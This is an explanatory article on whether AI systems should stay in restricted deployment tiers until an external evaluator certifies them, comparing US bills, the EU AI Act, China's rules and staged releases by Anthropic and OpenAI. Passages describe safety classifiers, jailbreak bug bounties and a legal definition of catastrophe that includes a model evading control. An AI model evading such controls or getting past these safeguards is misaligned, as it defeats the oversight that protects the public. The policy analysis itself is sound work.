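# Whether AI systems should stay in restricted deployment tiers until an external evaluator certifies them

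## What access tiers, defaults and certificates are

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems first release a new system to a few users, or with some abilities switched off, and loosen the terms later. Each of these levels of permission is called an access tier. A tier sets who may use the system, with which capabilities, and under which safeguards. The restricted tier has the fewest users or the most limited capabilities of any tier in which the system is still in use. A wider tier allows more users, more capability or more autonomy than the restricted tier.

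The developer usually decides when a system moves from one tier to another. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed giving some of these decisions to an external evaluator, meaning a body outside the developer, public or private, that tests the system or reviews the evidence for its safety. A certificate is a finding by the evaluator that has the legal or contractual effect of opening a wider tier. Evaluators take time and sometimes reach no view, so there also has to be a default, which is the tier that applies while no valid finding by the evaluator exists. Under restriction by default, the system stays in the restricted tier until an evaluator certifies it for a wider one. Under permission by default, the developer may open a wider tier unless an evaluator or an authority finds against it.

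### What a tier can vary

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, launched two products that run on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. The company also planned a third arrangement for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it can look for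 misuse, a condition users can't see in the answers.

These arrangements differ in both who has access and what the model can do, so "wider" access can mean more users or more capability. Fable 5 is open to far more people than Mythos 5 but has less capability in the fields that the classifiers cover. The biology researchers and the cyber defenders would each get capabilities that the other group lacks. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic went from letting only a handful of organizations use such a model to releasing a public version in under three months. The release did not simply reverse the earlier restriction, because the public got a less capable version than those organizations had. Evidence that Fable 5's classifiers work does not show whether Mythos 5 is safe with those classifiers off, so a certificate has to specify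 the whole arrangement and not just the model.

Autonomy can vary too. The same model can answer one question at a time or work for days with authority to act on other computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks autonomy on five levels. At the highest, a system can acquire resources or start further agents.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases along six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, reachable through the cloud or a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. Whether the developer vets users is a separate choice, and vetting works much better for a hosted model than for a downloadable one, because people who have a copy can pass it on. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to release the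 weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful from a model it hosts, but it cannot take back software it has shared, as *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) emphasizes. Publishing a model's weights is the standard case of an irreversible release.

An access tier, which sets what people may do with a system, is easy to confuse with a risk tier, which classifies how dangerous the system is. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm, each with mitigations that the developer fixes in advance. A rule can connect the two kinds of tier, for instance by barring unvetted users from any system in a "dangerous" risk tier. But one model can be in several access tiers at once, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are,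 and the expected harm may differ in each.

### Evaluation, audit and certificate

An audit is a larger undertaking than an evaluation, though people often use the two words interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organization that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. For the most capable systems, the paper adds that the auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information.

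The testing of Fable 5 shows the difference between a test result and a judgement that a model is safe enough to release. Before launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. In over 1,000 hours of testing, participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of behaviour that the safeguards should block. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window. These results point in somewhat different directions, and neither settles whether Fable 5 was safe enough for the public, because that depends on how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough, which testing alone cannot determine. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and later agreed that they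 were "extraordinarily strong". This outside opinion is encouraging, although Anthropic is the one reporting it, but it does not establish what the safeguards had to withstand.

How much confidence an audit justifies depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

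A finding becomes a certificate when it has legal effect. An audit report on its own changes nobody's permissions, but if a statute, licence or contract provides that the wider tier opens once the report is favourable, the same report becomes a certificate. Some cases fall in between. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, and a government that refuses to buy unaudited systems has in effect made the audit a certificate for one customer.

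A system can be in the wrong tier in two ways. False clearance is certifying a system that is unsafe in the wider tier, and false restriction is keeping a system out of the wider tier when it would be safe there.

### When the default matters

The default applies only when the evaluator is silent, late or inconclusive. The table shows what happens to a system under each default, assuming the developer wants to open the wider tier as soon as it is allowed to.

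| What the evaluator has reported | Restricted by default | Permitted by default |
|---|---|---|
| Safe enough for the wider tier | Wider tier | Wider tier |
| Not safe enough | Restricted tier | Restricted tier, once the developer has closed the wider one |
| Nothing yet, or nothing by the deadline | Restricted tier | Wider tier |
| Tested, but inconclusive | Restricted tier | Wider tier |

After a clear finding, the two defaults can lead to the same level of access. Under permission by default, however, an adverse finding restricts access only if someone has the power to close the wider tier and closing it is still possible. It is possible with a hosted model, but not if the developer has already published the weights.

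The defaults also differ in their effects before the evaluator reports a finding. If an evaluation takes ten weeks, restriction by default keeps a safe system falsely restricted for that time, while permission by default leaves an unsafe system in use in a tier where it should not be. That exposure comes from the default rather than from a false clearance, since nobody has cleared the system yet. If the evaluation takes two days, both problems nearly vanish and the choice of default hardly matters. Much of the disagreement about defaults is therefore about how often evaluators will have nothing conclusive to report, and for how long.

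Some rules mix restriction and permission by default. One is deemed approval, which opens the wider tier if the evaluator misses a deadline. In the table, it moves a system in the third row from the left column to the right one on a fixed day. Suppose a law restricts systems by default but includes deemed approval after 30 days. If the evaluator had too few staff to finish any evaluation in that time, the law would amount to permission by default with a month's delay.

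A cautious developer can keep a system in the restricted tier for months under either default, because permission to release is not a requirement to release. Restriction by default requires less cautious developers to do the same.

### The other choices

The effect of a default depends on a second choice, the certification standard, which sets what the developer or evaluator must show, and how convincingly, before a certificate is issued. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims instead to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. If that is right, a model like Fable 5 could never meet a standard that required proof that no such jailbreak exists, and restriction by default would permanently ban it from the wider tier. A very lax standard would make restriction by default little more than paperwork.

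The evaluator could be a government institute or a private auditor, and some US bills would have governments license private evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs). A developer can also evaluate its own model, but its finding is then not a certificate in the sense used here. When Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group in April 2026, it said that wider release would require safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. In June it judged that it had met this condition, so the process had every part of a certification scheme except an external evaluator. The standard may come from a different body than the evaluator. Caputo and colleagues describe who sets acceptable levels of risk as a political question, which governments have so far left mostly to the companies.

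How long a certificate lasts matters more for AI than for most products, because developers keep changing the model, the software around it and the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The default applies whenever there is no valid finding, including after a lapse. If the default is restriction, a software update could return a system with many users to the restricted tier.

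The last choice is who may overrule the certificate, or the developer's own decision where there is no certificate. For example, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government applied export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both. If a scheme does not state whether a certificate protects against such an order, the developer cannot be sure how much protection it has.

### Where the ideas came from

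OpenAI ran the best-known early staged release in 2019, with its language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI built the model in four sizes and released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February. It held back the others for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. The 355 million version followed in May and the 774 million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out nine months after the first. Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four outside research groups access to study the risks. It found talk of misuse, but no direct misuse in the forums it could see. Meanwhile, other people had replicated the model, and OpenAI concluded that holding back the last version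 would not stop a motivated actor. OpenAI decided for itself when to open each tier, and it opened the widest one partly because it had found no direct misuse and partly because restriction no longer achieved much.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral party, either a "staged release board" or federal auditors, could decide who gets early access to a model. One reason was that auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

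"Structured access" is Shevlane's term for letting people use a system without handing it over. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and with which capabilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get round the use controls. He argued that releasing only some of the information about a model is a poor substitute. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers were worried about its outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had full use of the model, and the rest could do nothing with it. Shevlane's early example of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. He also noted that other bodies could make decisions about access instead of the developer,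 or governments could regulate those decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set AI safety levels with stricter requirements as a model's capabilities grow, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company could not comply with the safety procedures for a level. Under this approach, restriction is the default and the developer evaluates itself. The research organization GovAI reviewed a rewrite of the policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). The review credits Anthropic with the first framework of this kind, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and on balance prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. A developer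 can lift restrictions that it has imposed on itself whenever it wants. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in its own governance, the authority to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for putting the decision in government hands. It set out three ways to make developers comply with safety standards. The mildest was voluntary certification. A stricter option was a supervisory authority that could fine developers or deny them access to the market. This authority would mostly act after the fact, which amounts to permission by default. The strictest was to require a government licence for wide deployment of a highly capable model, which developers would get and keep by demonstrating compliance. The paper compared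 this to the rule that companies may sell a drug only after proper testing.

They also recognised that the restricted tier carries risks. Thieves can steal a model before release, and developers use models internally and with small groups of testers well before launch. They therefore suggested that developers might need a licence to develop a model as well as one to deploy it, and pointed to experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights and fly under special restrictions. They did not recommend licensing for the systems of 2023, because they thought the burden could be out of proportion to the risk. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

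## What laws and bills let a developer do before an evaluator has reported

Most laws and bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) let a developer open a wider tier before any external evaluator has reported. The leading US federal bills include little licensing of the kind that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023, and none of those bills is law yet. Keith described states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2 December 2026). Chinese law already requires restriction by default for chatbots offered to the public, and the European Union has adopted it for a small group of high-risk systems.

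Several laws and bills that sound strict let a developer open the wider tier before an evaluator has reported. A law can require an evaluation without making the release wait for the result, so a phrase like "mandatory testing" is not enough to tell whether the developer has to wait.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it the same day to its committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

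The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and larger developers have more duties. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the preceding three years, must also publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year whether it follows that framework. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. A company with $4 billion of revenue could therefore release a model of any capability without hiring an IVO.

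To open a tier, the developer has to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and "the extent to which a third party was utilized." The developer writes the report, and nobody has to approve it. A developer could truthfully report that it used no third party for a given model, although a large developer's framework has to explain how it uses third parties to assess risk.

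Giving a model to a small group of customers already counts as deployment, because the bill defines deployment as making the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The bill has no separate category for a restricted tier. It addresses wider access through the term "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are a new fine-tuning capability, a new feature and the release of the model's weights. A substantial modification requires a new report, again no later than the day of the change, so a developer could release the weights and publish its own risk assessment at the same time.

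Under one provision, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the government and paid a fee. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, so a developer could meet the requirement without having tested anything.

### What the licensed evaluator does

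An IVO assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. It reviews the company's whole risk management system, including internal use of models, and decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report goes to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.

The reporting schedule doesn't depend on when the developer releases models. If an IVO reports on 15 February and the developer deploys a new model on 1 March, the next report isn't due until mid-August, and the model can be in general use throughout that time. The IVO may report sooner, since its assessment is supposed to be ongoing. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a substantial modification, but neither an early report nor an extra assessment delays the release.

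There might also be no IVO for a while. The government has 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. The duty to hire an IVO then begins a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client, or 90 days after a developer becomes "very large", whichever is later. If no qualified organization applied for a licence, the duty would never begin, and developers could go on releasing models.

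After an unfavourable report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer passes the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. The bill fines a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its reports. It sets no penalty for a developer that answers that it disagrees and will carry on, although it leaves some "circumstances mandating corrective action" to later regulation. If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to say so, and the wider tier stays open in the meantime.

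The IVO's yardstick is a test of benefit against risk. The bill calls mitigation acceptable when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and the size of both. In symbols, this is roughly

q × B > p × L,

where B is the benefit, q the chance of obtaining it, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the chance of that catastrophe with the safeguards in place. A catastrophic risk, for this purpose, is a foreseeable and material risk that the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve weapons assistance that isn't publicly available, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

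This test is a poor fit for decisions about tiers because it weighs the model's total benefit against its total risk. A model might bring $6 billion of expected benefit in the restricted tier at almost no risk, while opening the wider tier would add $2 billion of expected benefit and $3 billion of expected loss. The model would still pass, with $8 billion of benefit against $3 billion of risk, even though widening access is expected to do more harm than good. Regulations could require IVOs to assess each tier separately, but the definition does not. The bill also does not specify how to weigh deaths against money or whose estimate of the benefits to use. The developer will usually have the most detailed estimate, and it has an interest in a high one.

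A model can also fail the test without anyone gaining the power to restrict it. The IVO must refer a case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but only if the model's failure poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also gives imminent risk as the condition for emergency orders. If an IVO concluded that a model's dangers exceeded its benefits but were not imminent, the developer could keep the wider tier open while it exchanged letters with the evaluator.

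The size of this gap would depend on the word "imminent", which the bill defines rather loosely as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, a Secretary could argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away. On that reading, almost any model that fails the benefit test for safety reasons could be subject to an order. A court might find the reading too broad, because the word "imminent" would then exclude very few risks.

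### Emergency orders and who has to justify them

The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the risk is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

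Without a renewal, the longest continuous restriction is 135 days. The first stage can be shorter. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. If the developer asks on the first day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the order ends around day 38.

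Once the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the case and while the provisional order is still in effect. If the department misses this deadline, the restriction lapses on day 45 and the developer may reopen the tier. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order" and let the developer see the information behind it. Under licensing, the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough. Except on constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, and they may set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten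 years in prison. The government therefore has strong powers once it acts, but it has to notice the problem, issue an order and justify it, then repeat most of this every 90 days.

An order may restrict only certain groups of users, uses or channels of access instead of suspending the model entirely, and it may depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. The Secretary could move a system from the wider tier back to a restricted one, for example by limiting it to vetted cyber defenders. This is probably the bill's most useful provision for managing access, although it requires the same finding of imminent risk as a full suspension.

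None of this works well against an irreversible release. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act in concert with them, and it covers modified versions of the model. But someone who has already downloaded the weights and runs them at home is unlikely to count as acting in concert with the developer, so the order would not stop them from using that copy.

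The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been in force in June 2026, the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been unenforceable if they were based in substantial part on that risk, but the clause would not have applied if they were based on some other concern about foreign access.

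The FRONTIER Act allows deployment by default but gives the government a strong but temporary power to intervene. Its evaluators inform the government and put pressure on the developer. Their reports are not certificates, because a favourable report does not open a deployment tier and a missing report does not keep one closed.

### The rewrite and the fight over state law

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from requiring certification before a model is released. It would bar them from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It defines auditing to include any requirement to obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of releasing a model. States would keep control of their own purchasing, so a state could still refuse to buy an uncertified system.

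Trahan is changing this part. Her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal one does and displace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If that version became law, a state could presumably require a certificate before release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. None of these reported changes would require a developer to wait for an evaluator before releasing a system. As of 1 December Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

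Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte hopes to pass a summer AI bill before then. The bill it describes would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year, which H.R. 9925 as introduced does not do, so he may have meant the broader Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act was developed.

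### Other federal bills

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would also let developers release systems without prior approval. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two conditions for coverage. Training the system must cost more than $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new system has no revenue from the previous year. Unless the department treated successive models as one system, a developer could therefore release a model at the widest tier and remain outside the Act during the months when the least is known about it.

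The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, comes closer to restriction. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying with the programme, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. To comply, a developer would have to take part and hand over what the department requests, such as code, training data or weights. The bill does not require the model to pass a test, so a developer that had cooperated fully could apparently deploy it while the department was still working through the results.

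Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. As summarized in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause would end when the agency is created, without requiring a finding about any particular model. Whether models would then need the agency's approval is a separate choice, which would determine the long-run default.

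Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, has proposed mandatory vetting of frontier models, and Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have a federal standards agency lead a process to "test and verify" them. Either process would restrict models by default only if developers had to wait for a decision and no response counted as a refusal.

### The executive order, OpenAI's blueprint and the accord

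President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary review in which the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Under the final order, officials cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A company can decline the review, or take part and release the model before the assessment is finished. A longer window would have given evaluators more time with the companies that chose to cooperate, but companies could still have released models before the evaluators reported.

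Outsiders cannot easily check how the review works. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy may be sensible for tests that involve classified matters, but it also prevents customers from knowing which tests a model passed when its developer mentions a government review.

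OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework gives the evaluator a deadline but no power to block a release, so the developer may ship once the deadline has passed. This resembles deemed approval but gives the evaluator less power, because the developer would still make the decision even after a prompt and damning report. The wait could still be useful, because a company would find it awkward to release a model days after a government evaluator had called it dangerous. But only embarrassment and perhaps liability would restrain the developer, and both are weakest when it is short of money or far behind its rivals.

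The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its signatories include SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed with officials on 3 December to hire, by 31 December 2026, an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may start work with no agreed standard to audit against. None of these milestones makes a release depend on the auditor's findings.

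### State laws and bills

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has the same basic rule as the FRONTIER Act. A developer must publish its own report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but it doesn't need approval. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Trahan's office lists SB 315, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the "closely related" state laws that the FRONTIER Act's original pre-emption clause targeted.

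As introduced, California's SB 813 (2025) would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and it would have given the developer a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. It would have affected liability but not permission to release a model, so it isn't certification in the sense used here. A developer that expects large lawsuits might still keep a model in the restricted tier until it is certified, but one with few assets to lose would have less reason to wait.

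AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. This may improve the supply of trustworthy evaluators, which any certification system would need. The bill would not require developers to obtain an auditor's finding before release.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides systems by use, and for high-risk uses the provider (usually the developer) has to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. For most of the listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or scoring creditworthiness, the provider does this assessment alone. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and may then put the system on sale without a report from an external evaluator.

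EU law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for only some AI systems. Notified bodies are organizations, often private, that member states designate to assess products. A provider of certain biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, needs a notified body's certificate if it has not fully applied the EU's technical standards or if none exist yet. If it has fully applied them, it may assess the system itself instead. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too. Where a notified body's certificate is required, the system cannot go on the market until the body issues it.

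A biometric system therefore has to wait for the notified body until a technical standard is published, after which a provider that follows the standard can approve the system itself. The EU in effect lets a precise standard replace an outside evaluator, which is reasonable if the standard covers most of what can go wrong, but much less so otherwise.

Under the Act, a national authority may also let a specific high-risk system into use for a limited period while its assessment is still under way, if there are exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. This is not deemed approval, because the authority has to decide on each system. These high-risk rules do not apply yet, so it is not known how often authorities will grant such exceptions.

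The most capable general-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act. Their developers must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. A signatory completes a risk assessment and reports on the model to the EU's AI Office, but can release the model without waiting for the office's approval.

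Under the Code, signatories must also use qualified independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that has searched early and in good faith, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but has found no qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

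Under the second exception, a developer that can't find an evaluator can still release the model, but in principle it needs a wider margin of safety to justify doing so. The developer decides how much wider, even though it has an interest in releasing the model. When external evaluators do take part, the developer takes their findings into account but still makes the decision itself. The European Commission can later require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the Code permits release by default once the developer has found an evaluator or has searched for one without success.

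### China

China has the clearest example now in force of restriction by default. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, a company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public submits the documents to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and waits until the filing is accepted. A company that builds on a model someone else has filed generally needs only a simpler registration.

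A system's tier depends on whether it is offered to the public in mainland China. The Measures do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to people there, so a firm can run a very capable model internally, or offer it to overseas customers, without filing anything.

Much of the assessment is about content. The national technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including speech that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company may run these tests itself or pay another organization to do it, but the model can enter the public tier only once the regulator accepts it. The Chinese system shows that a government can restrict a large number of models by default. It is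 weaker evidence that the same approach would work for catastrophic risks, because it is far easier to establish whether a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions acceptably than whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### The texts compared

The table gives the answer each text produces when no external finding is on file.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | May the developer open the wider tier? | Who can restrict access afterwards? |
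|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill; Trahan is rewriting it | Yes, after publishing its own report | The Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | House bill | Yes | The Department of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill from 2025 | Yes, if it has cooperated with the federal programme | The bar on deployment returns if the developer stops complying |
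| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both chambers | No, for the systems it covers | The ban already applies |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect; review is voluntary | Yes | Nobody under the order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Yes, once the deadline has passed | Not the evaluator |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Yes | The company itself |
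| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, after publishing its own report | Nobody under this law, though the state can seek fines |
| California SB 813, as introduced | State bill from 2025 | Yes, without the legal defence that certification brings | Nobody under the bill |
| EU AI Act, self-assessed high-risk systems | Adopted, not yet applicable | Yes, after assessing itself | National authorities |
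| EU AI Act, systems that need a notified body | Adopted; the high-risk rules do not apply yet | No, unless an authority grants a temporary exception | National authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary to sign | Only if the model is similarly safe or no qualified evaluator could be found | The European Commission |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | No, if the service is for the public | The internet regulator |

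## How restricted releases of 2025 and 2026 were decided and lifted

Anthropic and OpenAI held back several of their most capable models in 2025 and 2026, mostly by their own choice and twice because the US government stepped in. No independent certificate was enough by itself to end any of these restrictions, which is not very surprising because no US law required a release to wait for an evaluator. The cases are still useful evidence of what people relied on when they widened access, and how much outside testing counted when it had no legal force.

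### Thresholds the developers could not rule out

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. As Anthropic explained at the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy requires the stricter level unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below a capability threshold, so an inconclusive evaluation leads to restriction.

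The public could use Opus 4, but classifiers blocked a narrow category of requests, those for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They especially targeted long, multi-step help that would let people do more than they could without a language model. Anthropic did not try to block single, widely available facts, such as the formula of sarin. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are so large, these limits give the company time to notice a theft. A later Anthropic safeguards plan gives some users access to models whose output these classifiers do not restrict.

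Outsiders could look for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, but Anthropic chose the level of protection for Opus 4 and set no end date. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI reasoned in much the same way when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. The company applied the High safeguards anyway because the model was the first to pass its thresholds on all three of its cyber benchmarks. These were a set of professional hacking puzzles; CVE-Bench, on which the model exploited real flaws in web applications about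 90% of the time; and a simulated network, where it completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he wrote on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

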